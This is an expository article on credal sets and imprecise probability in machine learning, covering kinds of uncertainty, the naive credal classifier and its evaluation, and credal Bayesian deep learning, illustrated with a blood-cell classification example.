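# Credal sets in machine learning: what they can say about what a model does not know

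## Credal sets and the kinds of ignorance they might express

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that all count as plausible. Most probabilistic classifiers output one distribution over the possible labels for each input, whereas a credal predictor outputs a credal set, whose spread is meant to show how much the system does not know. The term comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi. The wider field is called imprecise probability, a name that dates back at least to a 1991 book by Peter Walley. Doubts about precise probabilities are older. In 1854, George Boole thought it "unphilosophical" to claim that the strength of an expectation can be measured on any numerical scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee in which each member holds one precise probability distribution. The committee as a whole, including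 its disagreements, represents the state of belief.

Credal predictors have existed in machine learning since at least 2001, when Marco Zaffalon published one. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, 2025) links the recent revival of interest in them to the search for a proper way to represent what a learner does not know.

### A prediction as a region of a triangle

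Suppose a laboratory wants to sort blood cells into three types, A, B and C. Technicians have labelled a few hundred cells by hand, and a program trained on those labels assigns each new cell three probabilities that sum to 1. For one cell it might return (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), meaning 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. Every such triple corresponds to a point in an equilateral triangle with corners A, B and C. If the triangle has height 1, the probability of A is the point's distance from the side opposite corner A, and likewise for B and C. A point at a corner gives that type probability 1, and the centre gives each type probability 1/3.

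Suppose the laboratory now trains three networks on the same labels, and for the same cell they return (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). These three points are the corners of a smaller triangle, and that triangle, including its interior, is a credal set. It contains the three predictions and every weighted average of them, such as the plain average (0.50, 0.33, 0.17). The set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members, and closed, meaning it includes its boundary. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) notes that authors usually, but not always, include both properties in the definition. The three corners are the set's extreme points, the members that no mixture of other members reproduces. The smallest and largest expected values of any quantity over the set always occur at extreme points, so a program computing them here only has to check three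 distributions.

The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Type A has a lower probability of 0.4 and an upper probability of 0.6, type B has 0.2 and 0.5, and type C has 0.1 and 0.3. The event "A or B" has 0.7 and 0.9. An event's upper probability is always 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite, so the 0.9 follows from C's lower probability of 0.1. Lower probabilities do not add up as ordinary ones do. Those of A and B sum to 0.6, but "A or B" has a lower probability of 0.7, because no member of the set gives both types their minimum at once.

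Summarizing the region by these intervals loses information. The distribution (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) respects the interval for every type but lies outside the filled region. In the region, the probability of A exceeds that of B by at most 0.3, while in the larger set of all distributions that respect the intervals, the gap can reach 0.4. Credal predictors use both kinds of set. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), for instance, uses the larger kind, which contains every distribution whose class probabilities lie within given lower and upper bounds.

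At one extreme, a credal set shrinks to a single point, and the credal predictor becomes an ordinary one. At the other, it fills the whole triangle and is called the vacuous set. Every type and every pair of types then has lower probability 0 and upper probability 1. The exception is the event "A, B or C", whose lower and upper probability are both 1. Chau, Hüllermeier and Sale (2026) label the full triangle the case of complete ignorance in *SIPTA Summer School*, their slides for a course on imprecise probability.

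### One point, two states of knowledge

A region of the triangle can distinguish two kinds of ignorance that a single point at the centre cannot. Suppose technicians have labelled 3,000 cells that look just like one cell, and exactly 1,000 turned out to belong to each type, while a second cell resembles nothing in the training data. A sensible classifier may return (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for both, based on a well-established frequency for the first and the lack of any reason to favour a type for the second. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) quotes Ronald Fisher, who called knowing that chances are equal and not knowing the chances "two quite different states of knowledge". The difference matters in practice because more labelled examples would help with the second cell but do almost nothing for the first. A credal predictor can return a tiny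 region around the centre for the first cell and the whole triangle for the second.

A Bayesian can still distinguish the two cells by spreading probability over the whole triangle instead of choosing a single point in it. This gives a distribution over distributions, or second-order distribution. For the unfamiliar cell, she spreads the probability evenly. For the familiar one, she starts with the same even spread and updates on the 3,000 labels, which produces a sharp peak at the centre. Both distributions average to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). But if one more lookalike of each cell turns out to be an A, the standard updating rule raises her probability of A from 1/3 to 1/2 for the unfamiliar cell, and only from 0.3333 to 0.3336 for the familiar one. Philosophers call the stability of the familiar cell's probability "resiliency", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among the standard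 defences of precise probability.

So the complaint about the centre of the triangle applies only to methods that report the average and discard the rest, as ordinary Bayesian prediction does. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a coin with unknown bias. The average probability of heads is 1/2 if every bias is equally probable, and also if the coin is certainly fair. Methods that keep the whole second-order distribution avoid this problem. The most common are Bayesian neural networks, which maintain a distribution over the network's parameters, and deep ensembles, which train several networks from different random starting points and treat their predictions as a sample.

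The even spread is harder to defend. It is meant to represent complete ignorance, but it implies specific beliefs. An even spread over the triangle gives odds of three to one against the proposition that more than half of all such cells are of type A. If the laboratory then decides to record young and mature A cells separately, an even spread over distributions on the four labels raises the average probability of A from 1/3 to 1/2, though nobody has learned anything about cells. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with a cube, since an even spread over its possible side lengths is not an even spread over its possible volumes. They attribute the problem to the fixed total of belief that a distribution must divide among the candidates. Raising the weight of one candidate means lowering another's, whereas adding a candidate to a set leaves the others unchanged. Statisticians have designed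 "non-informative" priors to reduce the problem, so the objection is not fatal, but the vacuous set does not need them because it gives A a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1 both before and after the relabelling.

Another argument for credal sets comes from how people choose between bets, and goes back to Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution lets both preferences maximise expected winnings, since the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. A second-order distribution does not help, because expected winnings depend only on its average. The credal set for the urn is a line segment in the triangle of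 distributions over the three colours, where red has probability 1/3, blue has any probability from 0 to 2/3, and yellow has the remainder. Combined with a dislike of bets at unknown odds, this set can explain the choices. But the choices may not be a good reason to use credal sets, since some economists attribute them to an ordinary suspicion that whoever offers the bet has rigged it.

A weakness of credal sets is that they only include or exclude distributions, without marking any member as more plausible than another. Chau and colleagues distinguish a distribution over candidate models, which describes how plausible each one is, from a credal set, which describes which ones should stay under consideration. A wide set does not always mean scant evidence. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, the resulting interval is wide even though there is plenty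 of testimony.

Performance does not settle the choice between set-based and distribution-based representations either. In *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built both from the same collection of network predictions, so that any difference had to come from the representation. Neither was uniformly better across 14 benchmarks, and the ranking depended on which number was used to summarise the uncertainty. In *probly*, a software library with a benchmark study, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) likewise found methods of both kinds among the best at identifying unreliable predictions and unfamiliar images. The case for credal sets must therefore depend largely on what they can express.

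### Randomness and lack of knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself, and more data of the same sort would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's lack of knowledge, and more information could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A person might be equally unsure about both, but could settle the second by looking the word up in a dictionary.

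A credal set represents aleatoric uncertainty by the randomness within each member and epistemic uncertainty by the extent of the set, as described in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*. A tiny region around (0.5, 0.5, 0) means the learner is sure that a cell is equally likely to be A or B. The whole edge between corners A and B means the learner is sure the cell is not C but has no idea how often cells like it are A. A single distribution cannot represent epistemic uncertainty, which is why Wang and colleagues treat an ordinary network's output as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty alone.

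The distinction depends on how the problem is set up. Suppose the program sees only the diameter of each cell, and A and B cells overlap in size. The type of a cell in the overlapping range is then a matter of chance. A second measurement, such as how grainy the interior looks, may separate the two types completely. That would remove the irreducible uncertainty, but the program would then have to learn a more complicated pattern, which takes more examples. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that neither kind of uncertainty is absolute, and that changing the setting can turn one into the other.

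How random a process seems can depend on what the observer knows. Slides by Chau and colleagues illustrate this with a sequence that begins 116, 304, 194, 341, 224, where each number is the remainder when 237 times the previous number is divided by 971. The sequence looks like pure chance to anyone who does not know this rule, although the rule determines every number after the first. A learner who is unsure about the process must therefore also be unsure how random it is. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* accordingly treats the aleatoric uncertainty of a credal prediction as a range of values, one for each member of the set.

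### Four levels of ignorance

"Lack of knowledge" still covers very different situations. Suppose the laboratory's program uses two measurements, diameter and graininess. Each cell is then a point on a chart, and the program's task is to draw boundaries between the types. A learning method's hypothesis space is the collection of models it can choose from. Its outcome list is the list of labels it can give probability to, here A, B and C. A learner can be ignorant at four levels.

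| Level | What the learner does not know | In the blood-cell example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parameters | Which model within one family is right | Where exactly the straight boundary between A and B runs |
| 2. Model family | Which of several listed families contains the right model | Whether the boundary is a straight line or a quadratic curve |
| 3. Misspecification | Whether any model under consideration is right | Whether the true pattern is something neither family can draw |
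| 4. Missing outcome | Whether the right answer is on the outcome list | Whether the cell belongs to a fourth type, D |

Ignorance of parameters is the most manageable kind. With 30 labelled cells, many straight lines separate A from B about equally well, but they classify new cells that fall between them differently. With 30,000 labelled cells, there is less room for such differences. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call this approximation uncertainty and note that a sound learning method will eventually find the best model in its hypothesis space as the data keeps growing.

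However, the best model in the space may not be a good one, and the choice of space affects how sure the learner seems. In one of their examples, every straight line that fits the training data assigns a new point to the same class. When quadratic curves are also allowed, some of the models that fit the same data assign it to the other class, so the earlier agreement came from the restriction to straight lines. In this case, we can treat ignorance about the family as ignorance about parameters by merging the two families, because a straight line is a quadratic curve with its curved terms set to zero.

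Such a merger cannot resolve misspecification, because somebody would first have to think of the family that the hypothesis space is missing. Suppose that, as diameter grows, the cells alternate between the types in four bands, in the order A, B, A, B. At any given graininess, the cell type then changes three times, but a quadratic curve allows at most two changes. Collecting more cells will identify the best quadratic curve with growing confidence, but that curve will still be wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the term "model uncertainty" for doubt about the hypothesis space in general, whether or not the alternatives are listed, but the learner can compare only listed ones. They consider even that comparison impractical, and observe that most inference proceeds as if the model were valid.

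A large neural network can draw four bands, or forty, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that model uncertainty "essentially disappears" for such flexible methods, provided the other assumptions hold. One of these assumptions is that new cells come from the same source as the training cells. If the laboratory changes its stain, the pattern that the network learned may no longer apply, however flexible the network is. Flexibility also increases uncertainty about the parameters, since a richer hypothesis space leaves more models consistent with the same amount of data.

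Another assumption is that the list of outcomes stays complete. Hüllermeier and Waegeman imagine a coin-tossing experiment in which a new rule makes "invalid" a possible result, and they note that real classification problems lose old classes and gain new ones over time. In the laboratory example, this happens when a patient's blood contains cells of type D, which is not on the list. A larger network would not help, because it would still return three numbers that sum to 1. The new cell need not look unusual, either. It might land on the chart in the middle of the B cells, where the program has thousands of examples to support a confident prediction. Conversely, a type A cell under a new stain is an unfamiliar input, even though its correct label is on the list.

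### Unawareness

When a possibility plays no part in someone's reasoning, Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* calls this limited awareness, and economists call it unawareness. On Steele and Stefánsson's definition, a person is aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection. Being unaware of a possibility is therefore different from thinking it improbable. A technician who gives type C a probability of one in a thousand is aware of type C. Their stock example of limited awareness is a conservationist who wonders whether a moth will eat an invasive cactus if she releases it. It never occurs to her that the moth might become a pest itself.

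Steele and Stefánsson describe changes in awareness using an awareness context, which is the set of basic propositions a person has available at a given time. Her possibilities are the combinations of those propositions that she regards as consistent. Awareness can grow by refinement, where some possibilities become more detailed, or by expansion, where new possibilities are added and none of the old ones gains detail. In their example, a tenant deciding whether to buy a flat has considered that her rent might or might not rise. When she realises that interest rates could go up, she splits possibilities she already had, which is refinement. When she realises that the landlord could sell the flat she rents, she adds a possibility incompatible with both earlier ones, which is expansion.

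In the laboratory example, dividing type A into young and mature cells is refinement, and A's probability can be split between the two subtypes. Discovering type D is expansion, and D can have positive probability only if the total probability of A, B and C falls below one. The triangle of distributions over A, B and C becomes one face of a tetrahedron with D at the new corner, and D has probability zero everywhere on that face.

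The definition of unawareness is about people who make decisions. By extension, a three-output classifier is unaware of type D, whatever its makers know, because it has no way to factor D into its answer. The haematologist who specified the outputs may know about type D and have left it out because it is rare. Misspecification, a mismatch between a hypothesis space and the world, also need not involve unawareness on the modeller's part. She may accept it knowingly to save computing time, or the right model may never have occurred to her. Only the second is unawareness, and Steele and Stefánsson would count it as such whether she lacked a scientific concept or was just absent-minded.

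A person can expect that there are possibilities she has not thought of without being able to name any, which is called awareness of unawareness. For example, laboratory staff who start to receive samples from a region whose diseases they have never seen may reasonably expect that some cell types are missing from their list. Steele and Stefánsson argue that such expectations are coherent, against the view that one cannot anticipate what one cannot conceive. On their account, a person who has such an expectation can add a catch-all to her list, meaning "none of the listed ones". They do not build a catch-all into every reasoner's state of mind, partly because some reasoners do not suspect that they are missing anything. Similarly, a classifier whose only outputs are A, B and C cannot represent the possibility that a class is missing.

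*Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025), a position paper, argues that modelling second-order uncertainty is critical if models are to "truly" know when they do not know. In July 2026, Chau and colleagues, who work on credal methods themselves, still listed model uncertainty and data from unfamiliar sources among the open problems. Knowing when one does not know means something different at each of the four levels of ignorance: doubt about parameters, doubt among listed model families, doubt about whether any model considered is right, and doubt about whether the right answer is on the list. A system might be able to represent that 30 cells are too few to fix a boundary, but not that the boundary has the wrong shape or that the cell in front of it is a D. The question is therefore which of these levels a credal set can express.

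## Building a set from counts: the naive credal classifier

The earliest credal predictors in machine learning build their sets from counts. Marco Zaffalon's naive credal classifier changes only one step of naive Bayes, the choice of a prior. *A Credal Approach to Naive Classification* (Zaffalon, 1999) extended naive Bayes to credal sets, and *Statistical inference of the naive credal classifier* (Zaffalon, 2001) showed how to infer the new classifier from data.

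### From counts to intervals

Suppose the laboratory has labelled only five cells, three of type A, two of type B and none of type C, and has measured nothing about them. The raw frequencies give the next cell a probability of 3/5 of being an A and no chance at all of being a C, which is rash after five cells. The usual Bayesian remedy is a Dirichlet prior, a distribution over the triangle that has the same effect as adding a few imaginary cells to the real ones. Its strength s is the number of imaginary cells, and its proportions t say how they divide among the types. If a type has occurred n times in N cases, the probability that the next case belongs to it is

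(n + s × t) / (N + s).

The Laplace estimator, a common choice, adds one imaginary cell of each type, so A gets (3 + 1)/(5 + 3) = 1/2. Its prior spreads probability evenly over the triangle. Adding a fourth type that nobody has seen lowers A's probability to 4/9, a familiar weakness also noted in 2010 tutorial slides from SIPTA, the international society for imprecise probability.

Zaffalon instead used the imprecise Dirichlet model, which Peter Walley published in 1996. It fixes s but allows every division of the imaginary cells among the types. A type's probability is smallest when none of them belong to it and largest when they all do, so it ranges from n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s). This range does not depend on the number of types, so adding a fourth does not change A's interval.

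With s = 2, the intervals from the five cells are [3/7, 5/7] for A, [2/7, 4/7] for B and [0, 2/7] for C. The credal set is a small triangle inside the large one, with corners at (5/7, 2/7, 0), (3/7, 4/7, 0) and (3/7, 2/7, 2/7), where both imaginary cells are of type A, B or C respectively. In this model the intervals describe the set completely, which was not true of the set built from three networks.

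Zaffalon turned the set into an answer using credal dominance, one of the rules for deciding with a credal set. One class dominates another if it is the more probable of the two under every distribution in the set. A dominates C, because A still leads by three to two when both imaginary cells are Cs. A does not dominate B, because two imaginary Bs would put B ahead by four to three. The classifier returns every class that no other class dominates, here {A, B}. Comparing the intervals alone would give the same answer in this example, but credal dominance can also hold when intervals overlap, for instance if A's probability varies but always exceeds B's by 0.1.

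Without features, a class dominates another exactly when its lead in the counts is greater than s. If A and B keep occurring in the ratio of three to two, the answer narrows to {A} by the fifteenth cell, when the counts are nine and six. Each interval has width s/(N + s), which is 0.29 after 5 cells, 0.04 after 50 and 0.004 after 500. With no cells, every interval runs from 0 to 1 and the credal set is vacuous. With 3,000 cells split evenly among the three types, each interval runs from 0.3331 to 0.3338. These two credal sets differ, as they should, but the classifier returns {A, B, C} for both, so a user who sees only the list of classes cannot tell the two cases apart.

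The larger s is, the more evidence it takes to settle on one class. A lead of two cells is enough when s = 1, but it takes three when s = 2. Walley argued for values between 1 and 2. Removing the limit on s would leave every interval at [0, 1], however many cells the laboratory labelled. Corani and Zaffalon (2008), in *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*, therefore speak of "near-ignorance" and note that full ignorance is incompatible with learning.

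### Adding features

Naive Bayes assumes that features are independent within each class, so it can score a class by multiplying the number of examples in it by the proportion of those examples that have each observed feature value. Suppose the laboratory has four A cells and four B cells. Three of the As and one of the Bs are large, and two of each type are grainy. For a new cell that is large and grainy, A scores 4 × 3/4 × 2/4 = 1.5 and B scores 4 × 1/4 × 2/4 = 0.5, so raw frequencies give A a probability of 1.5/(1.5 + 0.5) = 0.75.

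In the naive credal classifier, the imaginary cells have features too. With s = 2, the worst case for A is that both are large, grainy Bs. B then scores 6 × 3/6 × 4/6 = 2 against A's 1.5, so A does not dominate B and the classifier returns {A, B}. With ten times as many real cells in the same proportions, the two imaginary cells raise B's score only from 5 to about 6.3. A scores 15, so the classifier returns A alone. Corani and Zaffalon's program finds the exact worst case for each pair of classes by minimising a function of one variable, the share of the imaginary cells that goes to the rival class.

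A single zero count can prevent a class from dominating any other. If no A cell in the training data was grainy, some priors in the set put the probability that an A cell is grainy arbitrarily close to zero, so A cannot dominate when the new cell is grainy, however well its other features fit.

Corani and Zaffalon's 2008 paper introduced a second version, which also handles missing values. Most classifiers ignore these, which is harmless if the values are missing at random, but not if, say, the instrument that measures graininess tends to fail on grainy cells. The second version lets the user specify for each feature whether values go missing at random or for unknown reasons. If the reasons are unknown, the classifier considers every way of filling the gaps, both in the training data and in the new case. One class then dominates another only if it wins under every prior and every filling.

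### Where naive Bayes goes wrong

Corani and Zaffalon tested both treatments of missing values on 18 public data sets. They used half of each for training and half for testing, deleted 5% of the feature values at random, set s to 1, and averaged over 100 repetitions. Naive Bayes was right 80.5% of the time overall.

| | Gaps treated as random | Gaps treated as unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the credal classifier returned one class | 91.1% | 33.0% |
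| Accuracy of naive Bayes on those cases | 83.2% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy of naive Bayes on the other cases | 48.4% | 74.2% |
| Average number of classes returned in the other cases* | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| How often those classes included the right one* | 84.0% | 97.9% |

*Only data sets with more than two classes, which had 8.8 on average.

In every data set, naive Bayes was less accurate on the cases where the credal classifier returned several classes. The first column is more impressive, because the credal classifier returned several classes for about a tenth of the cases, and naive Bayes got more than half of those wrong. The second column mostly shows what is lost by distrusting every gap in the data when the gaps are random.

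The credal classifier can return several classes when naive Bayes is confident, and a single class when naive Bayes reports a probability near 50%. Naive Bayes gave its chosen class a probability above 90% in 62% of all cases. With gaps treated as random, the credal classifier returned several classes for only 1.5% of these confident predictions, but naive Bayes was right on 54% of that group, compared with 94% of the other confident predictions. On a data set of spam emails, the credal classifier returned a single class for about 40% of the messages to which naive Bayes gave a probability between 50% and 55%. The width of the interval depends on how many training cases resemble the new one, which a single probability does not show.

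In another experiment, Corani and Zaffalon tested the cautious treatment of gaps on the task of guessing the party of members of the US Congress from three votes. They hid two of the votes for about a quarter of the training cases, all from one party, and for about a quarter of the test cases, all from the other. Naive Bayes had an accuracy of 88.2% in cross-validation, which tests a classifier on held-back parts of the training data, but 71.4% on the test set. The version that treats gaps as unexplained returned a single party for 55.3% of the test cases and was right on 99.2% of those. Because they designed this pattern of gaps to cause trouble, the experiment is weak evidence of how often such failures occur. It does show that a credal set can protect against a change between training and use if the designer has allowed for that kind of change.

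The same caution can be excessive. On a data set about eucalyptus trees, the cautious version returned all five classes for 35 cases that naive Bayes classified correctly. All 35 lacked a value for the tree's vigour, and each class had some level of vigour that never occurred with it in the training data, so no class could dominate. When Corani and Zaffalon added the information that the missing value was one of the lowest five of the seven levels, the classifier returned only the correct class for 32 of the 35.

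### Successors

Credal model averaging applies the same idea to the choice among models. Bayesian model averaging combines the predictions of several models, weighting each by its probability given the data, which requires a prior over the models. Corani and Antonucci (2012), in *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients*, replaced that prior with a set of priors. Their models relax the independence assumption a little, since each lets all the features depend on one chosen feature as well as on the class. The set contains every prior that gives each model a probability of at least 0.01, so with ten models each one's prior probability ranges from 0.01 to 0.91. Without the lower limit, the set would include priors that put all their probability on one model. No data can change such a prior, so data could not narrow a set that contained all of them. The resulting classifiers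 returned small sets of classes, which usually included the right one, in the cases where single-prior averaging was less accurate.

This moves from ignorance about parameters to ignorance about which of the listed model families is correct. It does not cover misspecification, because model averaging assumes that one of the listed models generated the data, which Corani and Antonucci say is generally untrue.

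Antonucci and Cattaneo (2011) dropped the set of priors in *Likelihood-Based Naive Credal Classifier*. They kept every naive Bayes model that gives the training data a high enough probability. The likelihood-based methods of 2025 and 2026 apply this idea to neural networks.

Credal decision trees drop the independence assumption. A decision tree sorts cases by one feature after another until each group, or leaf, is fairly uniform. The leaves often hold only a few training cases, and the interval formula can turn the counts in a leaf into a credal set. A random forest combines many trees grown on random variations of the data, and a credal forest can also form a credal set from the trees' differing estimates. Manchingal's doctoral thesis on neural networks, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), discusses credal random forests alongside the naive credal classifier.

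The naive credal classifier is often criticized for returning too many classes. Moral-García, Castellano and colleagues (2021), in *Using Extreme Prior Probabilities on the Naive Credal Classifier*, changed how it computes the bounds for each feature. Their version returned fewer classes than the original and included the right one about as often. It also returned fewer classes than a credal decision tree but missed the right one more often, and the two showed no statistically significant difference in overall performance. More recently, Chen, Gilet and colleagues (2025), in *Credal discrete classifier*, presented a new method that also aims to balance accuracy against the number of classes returned.

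### Scoring a vague answer

A classifier that always returns every class is useless, even though its answer always includes the right one. If credal classifiers are scored as correct whenever their answer includes the right class, they may look good merely by being vague. Comparing the accuracy of naive Bayes on the two groups of cases avoids this problem, because naive Bayes would be equally accurate on both if the credal classifier returned several classes at random. But the comparison does not show whether a user should prefer the credal classifier. That requires a score that penalizes vague answers.

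The simplest score is discounted accuracy, which awards 1/k to an answer of k classes that includes the right one and 0 to any other. Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2011), in *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers*, derived it from a betting game in which the classifier may bet on only one class at a time. If the right class is among the k and an opponent sets their probabilities, the classifier can guarantee itself at most 1/k on average, by picking one of the k at random. They also found the score too harsh. A doctor who always lists all n possible diseases and a doctor who names one at random both score 1/n on average, although the first admits to knowing nothing.

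Their remedy is to let the user be risk-averse. The first doctor earns 1/n every time, while the second earns 1 occasionally and 0 otherwise, so a risk-averse user prefers the first. With two classes, the user only has to say how much the answer "either" is worth. Zaffalon and his co-authors thought values between 0.6 and 0.8 reasonable and chose 0.65. At that value, the credal classifier beats naive Bayes whenever naive Bayes is right on fewer than 65% of the cases where the credal one returns both classes.

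They tried this on a data set with two classes and 36 features. As the number of training cases rose from 5 to 150, the share of cases for which the credal classifier returned a single class rose from 2% to 85%. On the cases where it returned both, the accuracy of naive Bayes stayed between 59% and 65%. The credal classifier therefore scored slightly higher with "either" valued at 0.65, but naive Bayes would have scored slightly higher with it valued at 0.6. With five training cases, the credal classifier earned nearly all of its score by returning both classes. The objection from vagueness therefore still applies in a milder form, because the comparison depends on a value that the user has to supply. It also depends on how often the user bets. Zaffalon and colleagues contrast a patient who cares about one diagnosis with a trader who makes many transactions a day. Over many bets, random guesses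 average out and the advantage of the steady reward disappears.

More recent scores also use a number of this kind. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) scores the credal set itself instead of the list of classes. The score adds the set's distance from the correct label to a penalty for its size, and the user sets the weight of the penalty.

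### What the counts cannot change

The naive credal classifier is imprecise about the prior and, in its second version, about missing values. Its designers fix everything else beforehand, including the features and the categories into which they divide each measurement.

Every distribution in the set also shares the independence assumption. Suppose A and B cells are equally common, and 60% of As but only 40% of Bs are grainy. A grainy cell is then an A with probability 0.6. If the laboratory records graininess with two instruments that always agree, naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice and gives 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. The credal set does not widen to account for this error. As the laboratory labels more cells, the set narrows around 0.69 and eventually excludes the true value of 0.6.

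The outcome list is fixed in the same way. Type C was on the list, so it had an upper probability of 2/7 after five cells even though nobody had seen one. Type D is not on the list and has no interval. The formula would give a catch-all category an interval only if somebody had listed it. Newer credal classifiers have the same limit. In *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, Wang and Chau (2026) train a neural network on labels that are credal sets, to preserve disagreement among annotators, but both the labels and the predictions range over a fixed number of classes.

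## Building a set from several priors and network designs

The naive credal classifier varies only the prior. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (Caprio, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to neural networks and also varies the network design. The method trains one Bayesian neural network for each combination of prior and design, then builds a credal set from the networks' predictions.

### Bayesian neural networks

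A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its architecture is the arrangement of its layers and connections. Ordinary training looks for one setting of the weights that fits the labels well. A Bayesian neural network instead starts from a prior, a probability distribution over all possible settings. Training multiplies each setting's prior probability by its likelihood, which is how probable that setting makes the training labels, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The resulting distribution, called the posterior, usually covers many settings that fit the training data but give different predictions for new inputs. To classify a new cell, the program draws perhaps twenty settings from the posterior, runs the network with each and averages the predictions.

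Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a network with millions of weights. A common substitute is variational inference, which searches a family of manageable distributions for the one closest to the posterior. The usual family consists of Normal (bell-shaped) distributions in which every weight is independent of the others.

### The six steps

The first three steps take place during training and the last three whenever a new input arrives.

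1. The user chooses K priors over the weights.
2. The user chooses S likelihoods. In classification, this means choosing S network architectures.
3. The program computes an approximate posterior for every pair of prior and likelihood, K × S in all.
4. Each posterior yields a predictive distribution over the outcomes for the new input. These K × S distributions and all their mixtures form the credal set.
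5. The program computes the aleatoric uncertainty and an upper and lower bound on the epistemic uncertainty.
6. The program returns a small region of outcomes to which every distribution in the set gives a probability of at least 1 − α, where the user picks α.

For the first step, Caprio and colleagues suggest Normal priors centred on negative, zero or positive weights, each with a variance of 3 or 7. Combining these six priors with two architectures means training twelve networks. They think two to five priors and likelihoods are usually enough.

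The region in the last step is the imprecise highest density region. Caprio and colleagues illustrate it with three distributions over five outcomes and α = 0.1.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 | Outcome 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Second distribution | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Third distribution | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

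Outcomes 1 and 2 have a combined probability of 0.95 under the first distribution but only 0.8 under the other two. Adding outcome 3 brings the totals to 0.98, 0.9 and 0.95. No other region of three or fewer outcomes reaches 0.9 under all three distributions, so the answer is {1, 2, 3}. A user who wants a single outcome can instead take the one with the highest lower probability, which here is outcome 1, at 0.5.

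In practice, the program finds the smallest sufficient region for each distribution separately and returns the union. This gives {1, 2, 3} here as well, but the union can be larger than necessary. Suppose two distributions over the cell types A, B and C are (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) and (0.84, 0.06, 0.10). The smallest 90% region is {A, B} for the first and {A, C} for the second, so the program returns all three types. But {A, B} would be enough, since its probability is 0.95 under the first and 0.90 under the second. Caprio and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller region exists and leave finding it for future work because that would take much more computation.

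The guarantee applies only to distributions in the set, so if the true distribution is not among them, the region may miss the right outcome with probability greater than α.

### Finitely many corners, infinitely many mixtures

Caprio and colleagues describe their method as an infinite ensemble of Bayesian neural networks that uses only finitely many of them. The smallest and largest probabilities of any event occur at the corners of the set, so checking the corners is enough. In the triangle built from three networks, for example, an even mixture of the second and third distributions gives the region {1, 2, 3} a probability of 0.925, halfway between their 0.9 and 0.95.

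Exact Bayesian updating turns a mixture of two priors into a mixture of their posteriors, although the weights change. If the priors start with equal weights and the first makes the training labels four times as probable as the second does, the posteriors get weights of 4/5 and 1/5.

The method measures both of its uncertainties with entropy, a measure of randomness. The lowest entropy in the set always occurs at a corner, and this is the method's aleatoric uncertainty. The highest may not occur at a corner, because a mixture can be more random than any of its components. For example, an equal mixture of a distribution that is certain of A and one that is certain of B gives each outcome a probability of one half. The gap between the highest and lowest entropy at the corners is therefore only a lower bound on the epistemic uncertainty. The upper bound adds the logarithm of K × S. With four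 networks, this addition is about 0.6 on the scale that Caprio and colleagues use, while the lower bounds in their tests across image collections averaged between 0.06 and 0.22. They track only the lower bound, since the addition is constant. That is reasonable for comparing inputs, but the bounds are too far apart to give much information about the absolute amount of epistemic uncertainty.

### What the approximation can lose

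Variational inference can erase differences between posteriors. Suppose a network has two weights. Under one posterior they tend to rise together, and under another, its mirror image, one tends to rise when the other falls. An approximation that treats the weights as independent cannot represent either tendency, so it replaces both posteriors with the same distribution. Caprio and colleagues concede that all the posteriors could collapse to a single point in this way, which would make the system understate its uncertainty. They think this is highly unlikely in practice, and advise users who encounter it to try a different family of distributions, measure of closeness or method of approximation. A partial collapse would be harder to notice because the set would still have some width.

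The method also takes a lot of computation, since five priors and five architectures require 25 networks. In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, a single network took about three hours to train on ImageNet, a large image collection, while ensemble-based methods took about 25 hours. Caprio and colleagues recommend non-Bayesian methods to users who care most about speed, and suggest evidential learning as a possible way to avoid the extra computation. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) describes one such method, in which a network produces virtual counts of observations and the credal set represents uncertainty about which of several likelihoods is correct.

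### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

Caprio and colleagues tested their method on four image collections with ten classes each: CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles), SVHN (house numbers), MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). For each collection they trained four Bayesian networks with the same architecture, so K was 4 and S was 1. The four priors came from different random seeds, which is a weak substitute for choosing four priors based on considered beliefs about the weights. The baselines were the most accurate of the four networks and an ensemble that averages all four.

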